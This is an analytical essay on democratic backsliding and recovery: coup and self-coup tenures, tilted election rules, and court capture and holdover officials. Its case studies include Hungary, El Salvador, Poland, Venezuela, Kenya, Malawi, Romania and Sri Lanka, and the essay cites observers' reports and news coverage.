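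Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, self-coup leaders stayed in office for an average of 9.4 years after their lawful term should have ended, and coup leaders stayed for an average of 6.6 years. After five years, at least 41 of the 60 self-coup leaders were still in office, compared with at least 61 of the 154 coup leaders. Leaving out shorter tenures probably makes coup leaders look more durable than they were, because they face their worst dangers early.

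The thesis reaches a weaker conclusion than Zhu's paper, which found a significantly higher risk of removal for coup leaders. In the thesis, the difference is no longer statistically significant once the model controls for regime type and for economic and political conditions that change over time. With these controls, the estimated risk of removal at any given moment is 22% higher for self-coup leaders (hazard ratio 1.22) and 26% higher for coup leaders (hazard ratio 1.26) than for leaders who came to power by regular means, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no difference.

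The type of regime mattered much more. Leaders of military regimes ran about three times the risk of leaders backed by a dominant party, and leaders of personalist regimes, where power rests with one man, ran 1.8 times the risk. But coups create military regimes, so a model that holds regime type constant may hide part of the effect it is meant to measure. The evidence is also limited, because the model includes only 20 forced removals among self-coup leaders.

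Zhu's results for democracy show a clearer difference between coups and self-coups. On the Polity scale, which rates countries from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, scores fell sharply after coups and typically returned to their earlier level within two years. After self-coups, they fell and stayed down. The return after coups is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because a dictatorship that regains its earlier score is still a dictatorship. The difference still makes sense, because a coup usually breaks the constitution openly and leaves its leaders under pressure to replace it, while a president who has bent the rules to stay in office can go on governing under them.

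How long a coup leader stays in power is a poor measure of whether a country has recovered, because soldiers often depose him to take his place. In Burkina Faso, Traoré removed Damiba after eight months, and military rule is now in its fifth year.

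## Elections rigged to keep the winner in office

A ruler can rig an election after people have voted, by falsifying the count, or before they vote, by tilting the contest. Falsifiers stuff ballot boxes, alter tally sheets or announce a total that matches no tally. They need many officials to help within a few hours, and they usually leave two sets of figures that someone can compare. In a tilted contest, officials may count every ballot honestly, but the incumbent already has an advantage from earlier decisions about district boundaries, the formula that converts votes into seats, television coverage, campaign money and who may stand.

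District boundaries alone can give a party most of the seats with a minority of the vote. Suppose a party has 45% of the vote in a region with five equal districts. If the boundaries give it 60% in three of them, it wins three of the five seats, while its opponents get nearly 78% in each of the other two.

A court that finds a false count can order a recount or a new vote. A tilted election is harder for a court to correct, because the unfair result may follow from a valid law. Only parliament can change such a law, and the people who gained from it hold the majority there.

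### Elections that are unfair but real

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term *competitive authoritarianism* in 2002 for regimes in which opposition parties can campaign openly and sometimes win, but incumbents abuse the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. Serious opponents who would be in prison, in exile or off the ballot in a closed dictatorship still sit in parliament, bring cases to court and publish newspapers, often at some risk, and the ruler has reason to worry about each election.

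Dictators are safer when their opponents can't coordinate, and even an unfair election helps opponents do so. Everyone knows the date, voting in secret carries little risk, and the count shows opponents, soldiers and officials how many people voted against the ruler. In a closed dictatorship, opponents have to guess whether anyone will join a protest, and those who guess wrong may go to prison. Regular elections also keep opposition parties in existence, so one is ready to govern if the ruler loses.

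A ruler can still weaken this remedy by using the majority won in one unfair election to make the next one unfair too. With enough seats, a party can rewrite the electoral law, appoint the election commission and choose the judges who would review both (El Salvador's ruling party replaced the country's constitutional judges in 2021). The party then needs fewer votes to win the same majority.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this loop matters. Suppose the challenger's vote share averages 47%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each election is independent of the last. The table gives the chance that the incumbent loses at least once.

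| Vote share the challenger needs | At the next election | Within four elections | Within twelve elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| Always 54% | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 50% at first, then 2 points more after each incumbent win | 23% | 34% | 35% |

If the tilt stays fixed, the incumbent is less likely to lose each election than without it, but the risk never shrinks further, so the incumbent eventually loses. If each win adds to the tilt, the reversal rate falls quickly towards zero. Nearly all of the risk then comes in the first few elections, and an incumbent who survives them is almost safe. Real opinion moves more than the model allows, since a recession or a scandal can raise a challenger's support far above its usual range.

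### How 45% of the vote became two-thirds of the seats

Hungary's election of April 2014 shows how the seat formula can give the winner a much larger share of seats than of votes. Voters chose 106 members of parliament in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, ran jointly with the small Christian Democratic party. The alliance won 2,264,780 of 5,027,820 list votes, or 45.04%, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014* (2014), the final report of Europe's main election-observing body. It took 133 of the 199 seats, or 66.83%.

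Most of the difference came from the constituencies. The opposition vote was split between a left-wing alliance with 26%, the far-right Jobbik with 20% and a green party with 5%, so Fidesz could come first almost everywhere without a majority. It won 96 of the 106 constituencies (91%) and 37 of the 93 list seats (40%), the latter slightly less than its share of the vote.

OSCE/ODIHR calculated that a change to Hungary's compensation rule gave Fidesz six extra seats. Hungary had long added the votes of losing constituency candidates to their parties' list totals, to compensate those parties for the seats they missed. The new law also added the winner's surplus, meaning the votes beyond what the winner needed to beat the runner-up. For example, if the winner gets 20,000 votes and the runner-up gets 12,000, the winner needs only 12,001, so the other 7,999 are added to the winning party's list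 total.

Changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the 199 seats, or at least 133. Fidesz had exactly 133, and without those six bonus seats it would have had 127, or 64%. Under a purely proportional system with the same 5% threshold, the same votes would have given it about 93 seats, seven short of a simple majority, although people might have voted differently.

The Fundamental Rights Center, a Hungarian think tank close to the government, replied that the system helped whichever force was more popular, not a particular group. According to XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014), it said the governing parties would have won 61% of the seats under the old rules. A lopsided result alone doesn't prove that anyone rigged the rules. In Britain in 2024, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote, in districts drawn by independent commissions.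 But if the think tank's figure is right, Hungary's new rules made an important difference, because 61% of the seats is enough to govern but too few to rewrite the constitution.

Seat calculations also leave out what affected the votes themselves. The observers found the 2014 count orderly, but three of the five television stations they monitored showed a significant bias towards Fidesz, and government advertisements were almost identical to the party's own. Hungarians in neighbouring countries who had never lived in Hungary could vote by post for a party list, while Hungarian residents who were abroad had to travel to an embassy or consulate to vote.

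### Hungary from 2010 to the defeat of Orbán

Fidesz began entrenching itself after winning an election under rules it had not written. In April 2010, after a financial crisis and a scandal that had wrecked the governing Socialists, it won 53% of the list vote and 68% of the seats. It used this two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution, in force from 2012, and to write or rewrite dozens of *cardinal laws*, which only another two-thirds majority can change. One of these, the electoral law of December 2011, cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and listed the new constituency boundaries in its text.

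The new majority changed how parliament nominates Constitutional Court judges so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also narrowed the court's power to review budget and tax laws. The constitution later repealed all the court's rulings from before 2012. When the court still struck down laws, parliament wrote several of them into the constitution so that the court could no longer strike them down.

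The government also lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62. András Baka, the chief justice, objected publicly, and parliament ended his term more than three years early. A new rule required the next chief justice to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's seventeen years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court ruled in 2014, and its Grand Chamber confirmed in 2016, that Hungary had violated his rights, but the judgment did not reinstate him.

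Long appointments extended the majority's influence beyond its term. Parliament elected the seven permanent members of the National Election Commission for nine years instead of four, and they would stay in office if a later parliament could not agree on successors by a two-thirds majority. Loyalists received similarly long terms as chief prosecutor and head of the media regulator. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report by the Council of Europe's observers, describes how this reversed the purpose of qualified-majority rules. These rules normally force a government to seek its opponents' consent, but a party with two-thirds of the seats does not need that consent and can use the rules to bind later governments that have fewer seats.

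| Election | Largest party | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45.0% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

Hungary's Fidesz won about 440,000 fewer list votes in 2014 than in 2010 but kept its two-thirds majority in parliament. The majority was so narrow that Fidesz lost it with a single by-election defeat in February 2015 and did not regain it until 2018. Fidesz won more than half of the vote in 2022, so elections tilted in its favor cannot explain all of its success.

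The government kept changing the election rules. In 2024 parliament redrew many constituencies, giving fewer seats to Budapest, where Fidesz was weak, and more to the surrounding county. Population changes may have justified a review, but no independent body took part. In June 2025 the majority abolished the cap on campaign spending. The State Audit Office then announced that it would look for hidden campaign finance only where it suspected foreign money, so it would not investigate the domestic groups that campaigned for Fidesz.

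One court, the Kúria (formerly the Supreme Court), resisted during the 2026 campaign by ruling several times that public broadcasters had treated the parties unequally. The Constitutional Court annulled those rulings, according to Political Capital (2026), a research institute that monitored the election with five other Hungarian organisations. In one case, a complaint made on 8 March did not get a final ruling until 13 April, the day after the vote.

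Yet Orbán lost to Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Magyar had broken with Fidesz in 2024 after the president pardoned a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Tisza won 53.2% of the list vote on a record turnout of almost 80%. It took 141 seats to Fidesz's 52, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Fidesz kept 10 constituencies, as many as the whole opposition had won in 2014.

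Fidesz had built an electoral formula that rewards the largest party, which was now Tisza. This partly supports what the Fundamental Rights Center had argued twelve years earlier. The winner's bonus was not decisive this time, because Tisza would have reached a two-thirds majority without it, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

Political Capital attributes the defeat mainly to the economy. Living standards had fallen since late 2022, and inflation had been the highest in the European Union. Pro-government outlets made up over 80% of the traditional media, but neither they nor large numbers of AI-generated videos could persuade people that they were better off. Magyar toured the country in person and reached rural voters whom earlier opposition parties had neglected. Most of those parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, and only five national lists stood,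 the fewest since 1990.

The size of the defeat also mattered. Fidesz had spent months alleging that Ukraine and the European Union were interfering in the election, and Political Capital thinks the party could have used those claims to contest a narrow result. Orbán conceded after Fidesz lost by more than 900,000 votes.

### What Orbán's appointees could block

Tisza took office in May 2026 alongside officials whom the old majority had appointed for terms that outlasted it. The president, Tamás Sulyok, could return bills to parliament or refer them to the Constitutional Court, where Orbán's appointees also sat. This allowed him to delay a law but not stop it, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s new prime minister to remove president and other ‘Orbán puppets’* (2026). Sulyok promised not to obstruct the new government and to sign the laws it needed to release more than €16 billion in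 frozen EU funds.

On paper the holdovers had a more dangerous power, because they could have forced a new election. Under the 2012 constitution, parliament cannot pass a budget without the consent of the Budget Council, whose three members are the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair appointed by the president. If parliament has not passed the year's budget by 31 March, the president may dissolve it.

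They could not use any of these powers for long against a government with 141 seats, because 133 were enough to amend the constitution and about 60 laws on key state institutions. With 125 seats, Magyar would have governed comfortably, but he would have needed Fidesz votes to shorten any constitutional term or change the electoral law. The members of the election commission would have stayed until September 2031, after the next scheduled election. Poland's government faced that kind of obstruction after 2023 because it lacked the votes to override a hostile president.

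Magyar asked President Sulyok and several other officials to resign, but promised to keep the central bank governor because he considered the bank's independence "sacrosanct". When Sulyok refused, parliament passed a constitutional amendment in July 2026 that ended his term on the ground that society had lost confidence in him. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. Sulyok signed the amendment on the last permitted day and called it "lasting proof" that those in power had trampled on the rule of law, as AP's *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026) reports.

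The same amendment restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). It also restored a retirement age of 70 for the court's judges, which forced its president, Péter Polt, formerly Orbán's chief prosecutor, to leave. On 11 August parliament voted 140 to 6 to elect András Baka, whom Orbán had removed as chief justice, as the new president of the republic.

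AP (2026) reports that by then the government had also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics accused of intimidating journalists and opponents, and suspended the news service of public radio and television. The government planned to write a new constitution over the following 12 to 18 months.

Sulyok accused Tisza of seeking more power in 16 weeks than Fidesz had taken in 16 years. Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, replied that Sulyok had never defended checks and balances while Orbán was dismantling them. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, describes the removals of Sulyok and Polt as "perilous but necessary". Leaving them in place would have let a defeated party keep a hold on the state through officials it alone had chosen. But removing them set a precedent for any future supermajority to end a constitutional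 term whenever it wishes.

The amendment's twelve-year limit on serving in parliament deserves more suspicion than it has received. It applies to every party but will keep several leading Fidesz politicians out of the next election. It has almost no effect on Tisza, which had never stood in a national parliamentary election before. The government's attitude to the electoral law will be a better test of its intentions, because a fairer formula would remove an advantage that Tisza now has. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has called for a complete overhaul of that law.

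### When courts cancel an election

Hungarian voters had to overcome the incumbent's unfair advantage themselves, because the judges who might have corrected it had lost the power or the will to do so. Judges in Kenya and Malawi did intervene against sitting presidents.

Kenya's election commission declared in August 2017 that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 45%. On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the result by four votes to two, the first time an African court had overturned an incumbent president's victory. The judges found that the commission had announced a result before it had all the forms from the polling stations and had disobeyed an order to open its servers to inspection, but they did not find that Kenyatta had lost.

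Kenyatta accepted the ruling but called the judges crooks and promised to "fix" the court. Parliament passed amendments that made a future annulment harder. The day before the new vote in October, the court was due to consider a petition to postpone it, but only two of the seven judges appeared, too few to hear the case. Gunmen had shot the deputy chief justice's driver the previous evening. Odinga boycotted the vote because the commission had not reformed, and Kenyatta won 98% on a turnout below 40%.

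In May 2019 Malawi's election commission declared President Peter Mutharika re-elected with 39% of the vote, against 35% for Lazarus Chakwera. Malawians called the vote the Tipp-Ex election because officials had used correction fluid on many tally sheets. Protests continued for months while five judges heard the evidence, and soldiers protected both the marchers and the judges. In February 2020 the judges annulled the result and ruled that a winner needs more than half of the votes. This requirement pushed the opposition parties into an alliance.

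The government then tried to send the chief justice on leave shortly before the new election. Lawyers and judges marched in protest until another court blocked the order. In June 2020, thirteen months after the flawed vote, Chakwera won with 59%. Malawi had undone a suspect election through its own courts and a new vote, without anyone seizing power. Five years later, voters returned Mutharika to office.

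Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, released intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, with thousands of accounts, undeclared money and signs of foreign backing. On 6 December, after voting in the run-off had begun abroad, the court unanimously annulled the whole election.

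The court acted because it considered the contest itself unfair, though nobody had shown that the count was false. Unfairness is much harder to prove than a false count. Investigators can compare a tally sheet with an official total, but they have no comparable way to show how many voters a video campaign persuaded. Doubts grew when journalists reported that a firm working for the governing National Liberals had paid for part of the online campaign that helped Georgescu.

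Critics objected that the court had acted on its own initiative, after confirming the same result, and had relied on intelligence summaries that the candidates had no real chance to challenge. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, with clear reasons and evidence they can disclose. The annulment also kept Iohannis in office past the end of his term, until he resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment. A captured court could use the same power to cancel any election its patrons lose, citing secret evidence.

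Later events mostly count in the Romanian court's favour. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, which deprived his supporters of their candidate. But Romania voted again in May 2025, five months after the annulment, and the governing parties' candidate failed to reach the run-off. Such a quick new vote and such a loss would be unlikely if the government had cancelled the first election to keep power. In the run-off, Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, beat the nationalist George Simion by 54% to 46%.

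### Venezuela since 2024

In Venezuela the opposition had stronger evidence than the judges had in Kenya or Romania, but no independent court to hear it. President Nicolás Maduro's officials had already skewed the election of 28 July 2024 by barring the opposition's most popular politician, María Corina Machado. A retired diplomat, Edmundo González Urrutia, stood in her place. On election night, with 80% of the results in, the electoral council announced that Maduro had won 51.2% of the vote and González 44.2%.

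The council reported 5,150,092 votes for Maduro and 4,445,978 for González, out of 10,058,774. Multiplying the total by 51.2% and 44.2% and rounding to the nearest vote gives exactly these figures. In a genuine count, the chance of both candidates' totals matching tenths of a percent this closely is about one in 100 million. This indicates that the council calculated the vote totals from percentages instead of reporting a count. It does not prove who won, because the percentages themselves may have been real.

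The tally sheets are better evidence. Venezuela's voting machines print a sheet at each polling station when voting ends, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Opposition volunteers collected and published sheets from more than 80% of the machines. These showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro. The council's final figures implied a total of about 12.3 million votes, so the missing sheets could account for roughly 1.4 million. Even if Maduro had won all of those votes, he would have lost by more than two million. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the election at the council's invitation, judged the sheets authentic. The council has never published its own results by polling station.

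Each domestic remedy then failed. The Supreme Tribunal, whose judges owed their seats to Maduro's allies, certified his victory in August 2024 without releasing any vote tallies. Police arrested about 2,000 people after protests in which more than 20 died. The army's commanders declared their loyalty to Maduro. A judge ordered González's arrest, and he fled to Spain in September. Several foreign governments recognised González as the winner, but Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

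The United States removed Maduro a year later, on 3 January 2026, when it bombed targets in Venezuela and its forces captured him in Caracas. The Supreme Tribunal ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she assumed the presidency on 5 January, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). The result of the 2024 election still did not take effect. The United States dealt with Rodríguez and later made an oil agreement with her government.

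The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that Venezuela still had no date for a presidential election on 3 December 2026. Rodríguez had promised a vote several times, but only after legal reforms. Machado returned in October after ten months abroad and said that a vote in July 2027 was "technically, perfectly possible". The Rio Times' *Machado Says Venezuela Could Vote in July* (2026) reports that she can now move freely, but that by her count the government still holds more than 400 political prisoners. Neither she nor González has a seat at the talks on the transition, which the United States supports.

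The military operation removed a president but left his institutions in place, so it does not yet count as a reversal. Even a free election in 2027 would let Venezuelans choose again without carrying out the choice they made in 2024. The American plan requires new judges first, then a new electoral council, and then a declaration that the presidency is vacant, which opens a six-month period for calling the election. The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026) explains that the National Assembly must approve all 32 new judges. The Assembly's members were elected in 2025, while Maduro was still in power, and its president is Rodríguez's brother.

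## Courts and offices that outlast the government that filled them

Removing a leader, by force as in Venezuela or at the polls as in Hungary, leaves his appointees in place. *Holdovers* are the officials and laws that an outgoing government leaves behind and that can block its successor. Judges are the hardest holdovers to deal with, because they serve long terms and politicians may not dismiss them for their rulings. This rule protects loyalists as well as independent judges.

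In a set of short commentaries by Youngs, Riedl and other scholars, Thomas Carothers and McKenzie Carrier compare attempts at democratic recovery in Brazil, Poland, Senegal and Zambia. They think a new government can undo restrictions on the media relatively easily, but that restoring judges' independence is almost always complicated and contentious.

### Capturing a court by lawful-looking steps

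A government can usually take control of a court without closing it. It creates vacancies by lowering the retirement age or adding seats, then fills them with loyalists whose terms run past the next election or two. If its sympathisers hold 6 of 15 seats, adding four more gives them a majority of 10 out of 19. The government then gives the court new powers, for example over who may stand for president, and asks the judges to approve whatever it wants to do next. Once they approve, opponents have no higher domestic court to turn to.

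Most of these steps have legitimate precedents. Parliaments change retirement ages to save money and add judges to clear a backlog, so early objections can sound alarmist. By the time the purpose is obvious, the judges who could have blocked the changes may have left.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, uses the term *autocratic legalism* for cases in which elected leaders use their mandates and ordinary lawmaking to dismantle the constitutional limits on their power. The American law professor David Landau coined *abusive constitutionalism* for the use of amendments and new constitutions to make a state significantly less democratic.

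### How long a successor has to wait

Suppose a constitutional court has 15 judges who serve nine-year terms, evenly staggered, so that an average of 1.67 seats fall vacant each year. A new majority in parliament needs eight seats to control the court, which takes about 4.8 years (8 ÷ 1.67). A parliament that sits for four years can fill only six or seven seats, so the judges appointed before it took office still hold a majority at the next election.

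Constitution writers stagger judges' terms so that no single election hands over the whole court. If both parties respect those terms, the delay slows a party that wants to capture the court as much as one that wants to restore it. But a party willing to add seats or force judges out can take control in months, and a successor that refuses to use the same methods then has to wait years to restore the court.

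Uneven terms can lengthen or shorten a new government's wait for a majority on a court. On a court with 15 judges and nine-year terms, if the old government appointed eight judges in its last year, none of them would have to leave for at least eight years, and a new majority could win two elections in a row and still lack control. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has the same size and terms, but its eighth vacancy under Donald Tusk's government opened in September 2026, less than three years after the government took office in December 2023.

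A president who refuses to swear judges in can also delay the point at which new judges outnumber old ones. Suppose that terms end at a steady rate but the president swears in only one nominee in three. After t years, 15 − 1.67t old judges remain and 0.56t new ones have joined them. The two groups are equal in size after 6.75 years, when the court has only seven or eight judges left. If the president swears in nobody, the old judges keep their majority until the last of them leaves. But the court shrinks below ten members after three years, and a quorum rule may then stop it from working.

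### El Salvador from 2021 to 2027

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, ended presidential term limits a little over four years after gaining its first legislative majority.

On 1 May 2021, the day the new majority took its seats, El Salvador's Legislative Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The judges ruled that evening that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but police officers escorted their replacements into the building. The new judges were allies of the president, according to Semana's *¿Bukele para siempre?*, and many observers called the dismissals a "technical coup". At the end of August, the Assembly passed a law forcing judges over 60, or with 30 years' service, to retire, which affected about a third of the country's judges.

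The constitution banned immediate re-election and said that a president could not stay in office even a day beyond his term. In September 2021 the new constitutional judges ruled that a president could stand again if he stepped aside six months before the next term began. Bukele took leave on 30 November 2023 and left a trusted colleague as interim president.

The Assembly had meanwhile cut itself from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a seat formula that favours large parties. In February 2024 Bukele won about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats. He resumed the presidency on 1 June.

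Voters still had one constitutional safeguard. One Assembly had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it, so an election always came in between. The outgoing Assembly approved a change to this rule in April 2024, and its successor ratified the change in January 2025. From then on, a three-quarters vote in a single Assembly was enough to amend the constitution.

TRT Español's *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida* reports that El Salvador's Assembly approved and ratified amendments in one day, 31 July 2025, by 57 votes to 3. The amendments ended the limit on re-election, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and abolished the run-off. They also brought the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027.

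The order of events mattered because friendly judges made the 2024 candidacy possible, and that year's landslide then supplied the votes to change the constitution. After May 2021, a body with formal authority approved nearly every step, and the people who might have objected on legal grounds had already lost their posts.

In July 2026, Bukele defended indefinite re-election in El Salvador, according to La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026). He pointed out that Canada, Germany, Japan and many other countries have no term limits, and that a legislature chosen by the voters had approved the change. The comparison is weak because nearly all the countries on his list have parliamentary systems, in which legislators can dismiss a prime minister at any time.

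His popularity is a better argument. In a CID Gallup poll of May 2026, 93% of Salvadorans approved of him, largely because violence has fallen to record lows. He would probably have won any fair election since 2021 that he was allowed to enter. So far, the damage mainly affects what will happen if Salvadorans turn against him, perhaps over the economy, and want to remove him. Salbert (2026), in *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, calls him the favourite for the election of February 2027. If he wins, he can stay until 2033, fourteen years after he first took office.

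### Poland's duplicate judges

The Polish dispute began with a smaller abuse by the side that later suffered a larger one. The lower house of parliament, the Sejm, elects the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, and the president swears them in. In October 2015 the outgoing centrist majority elected five judges. Three were to replace judges whose terms ended in November, but the other two were for seats that would not fall vacant until December, when a new Sejm would be sitting.

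President Andrzej Duda recognised none of the five judges the earlier Sejm had elected. The nationalist party Law and Justice (PiS) won the election on 25 October and on 2 December elected five judges of its own, all of whom Duda accepted. The Tribunal then upheld the earlier Sejm's choice for the three seats that fell vacant in November and rejected it for the two that fell vacant in December, as I-CONnect's *A New Step in the Polish Constitutional Crisis* recounts. Three of the PiS judges, whom Poles call *dublerzy* (duplicates), therefore held seats that already belonged to others.

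Two of the duplicate judges died in office, and PiS chose successors whose appointments had the same defect, according to Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?*. At the end of 2016 Julia Przyłębska, whom many considered loyal to PiS, became the Tribunal's president. As older judges retired, PiS filled their seats. European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that the party began to use the Tribunal for unpopular changes it did not want to put to a vote. In October 2020, for example, the judges struck down the law that allowed abortion in cases of severe fetal defects.

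### Poland after PiS lost power

Donald Tusk's coalition won Poland's 2023 parliamentary election without enough seats to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the former ruling party, Law and Justice (PiS), stayed in office until August 2025, and voters elected Karol Nawrocki, another PiS ally, to succeed him.

In 2024 the Tribunal ruled against the government's attempt to liquidate the public broadcasters, a Sejm resolution on the Tribunal's status and the removal of a senior prosecutor, according to I-CONnect's *The Rise of Illiberal Militant Constitutionalism*. The government objected that duplicate judges still sat on the Tribunal, ignored the rulings and stopped publishing them, as PiS had done in 2016 when the judges ruled against it.

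Ignoring the president was harder, because a bill becomes law only with his signature. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how Duda used his veto power and the Tribunal's authority to try to stop two bills that would have reformed the Tribunal. He also sent it a bill to overhaul the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. The Tribunal struck that bill down after 15 months, according to the English-language news site Notes from Poland. Neither holdover could have done as much alone, because a president gains little by referring bills to an independent court, and a captured court has trouble stopping a government that ignores its rulings.

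Until 2026 the coalition also refused to nominate judges to the constitutional court, whose legitimacy it denied, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). By March, six seats were empty. The refusal looks like a mistake in hindsight, because judges who joined one at a time would have been harder to shut out than six who arrived together, although Duda might have refused to swear them in too.

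On 13 March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges to the Tribunal, but President Nawrocki swore in only two. His office said that two were enough for the Tribunal to sit with a full bench and that it had doubts about how the Sejm had elected the other four (Anews, *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in*, 2026). The government replied that the president's role was ceremonial and gave him no right to choose among the judges. The other four took their oaths in parliament on 9 April.

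The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, had been national prosecutor under PiS. He did not give the four judges offices or cases. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to let them work, but the Tribunal denied that the European court had authority in the matter, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

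On 12 May a panel of the Tribunal ruled by three votes to two that the president had no duty to accept the oaths. OKO.press' *TK legalizuje bezprawne działania Nawrockiego ws. nowych sędziów* (2026) reports that a duplicate judge replaced one member of the panel shortly before the hearing and voted for the ruling. The other duplicate judge on the panel dissented. Judges from the Tribunal's old majority had thus approved the president's power to keep out the new judges, who threatened that majority.

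The Sejm elected a seventh judge in June, whom Nawrocki accepted, and an eighth, Maciej Berek, in September, whom he did not. Berek had recently served in Tusk's cabinet, which gave critics a reason to doubt that the government wanted an independent court. By then the new Sejm had chosen eight of the 15 judges, but only three of those eight could sit. The Venice Commission said that Nawrocki must urgently accept the excluded judges' oaths and that, if he refused, the judges could take the oaths in his absence and deliver them to him, according to UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*.

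### The takeover of October 2026

On the evening of 30 October 2026, several of the new judges entered the Tribunal while riot police secured the grounds. Hindustan Times' *Poland’s fight over its constitutional court gets physical* reports that one of the excluded judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days for obstructing the court's work and declared herself its acting head. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, turned his plane around and pushed his way into the building that night. He accused the government of "a forcible takeover of a constitutional body", according to The Straits Times' *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court*. Tusk replied that restoring the rule of law required decisive action and there was no other way.

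Four days later Korwin-Piotrowska convened the judges' general assembly. Eight judges came, all elected by the current Sejm, but the law requires ten. Continental Wire's *Can the Rule of Law Be Restored by Bending the Rules?* reports that they decided some of the absent judges should not count and voted that eight were enough.

On 26 November a three-member disciplinary court of the Tribunal suspended Święczkowski for 12 months and found that his removal in October was justified and lawful, according to OKO.press's *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026). This was the first judicial assessment of the takeover. It is unlikely to persuade Nawrocki's side, because the court belongs to the institution whose control is in dispute.

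By early December the eight judges were running the Tribunal. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed to assign the thousands of waiting cases to judges in alphabetical order. Korwin-Piotrowska says that under Święczkowski the Tribunal had not decided any constitutional complaints from citizens all year. She has an interest in saying so, but both sides agree that the court had stopped working normally, and each blames the other.

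### Sri Lanka after 2015

In Sri Lanka, officials held over from the old government stayed in office longer than the reformers who defeated it. President Mahinda Rajapaksa weakened the courts and filled the state with loyalists during his ten years in office. In January 2015 he lost an election to Maithripala Sirisena, a former minister of his who promised to limit the president's powers. Within weeks, Sirisena removed the chief justice by declaring that the appointment had never been valid. Parliament then passed a constitutional amendment that restored the two-term limit on the presidency and created a council to oversee senior appointments.

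Further reform stalled. Rajapaksa's loyalists still worked in many of the institutions that Sirisena had promised to change and could obstruct him, as Bianchi and colleagues explain. His own coalition was also divided. In October 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister, appointed Rajapaksa in his place and tried to dissolve parliament. The Supreme Court ruled the dissolution unlawful, and the dismissed prime minister returned in December. The reforms had enabled the court to stop a president. But in 2019 voters elected Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya, and within a year his majority had repealed most of the 2015 amendment.

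Holdovers were only one reason reform failed in Sri Lanka. Sirisena did as much damage to the reform coalition as Rajapaksa's appointees did, and Gotabaya won an election. The holdovers mainly delayed the reformers, who had less than five years.

### The restorer's dilemma

A new government that inherits a captured court can obey it or override it. If it obeys, the judges can strike down laws that would limit their power, and the capture continues. If it overrides the court, it weakens the rule that courts bind governments, and its successors may do the same to independent courts.

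In the collection by Youngs, Riedl and others, Nic Cheeseman and Licia Cianetti argue for obeying the rules. They point out that defeated autocrats stay in politics and sometimes win again. If reformers purge a court outside the rules, a returning autocrat inherits a precedent and a weaker institution. They also warn that "quick and dirty" repairs can make independent bodies more political and divide society further. Reformers who obey the rules can also hope to win by waiting, because judges' terms end.

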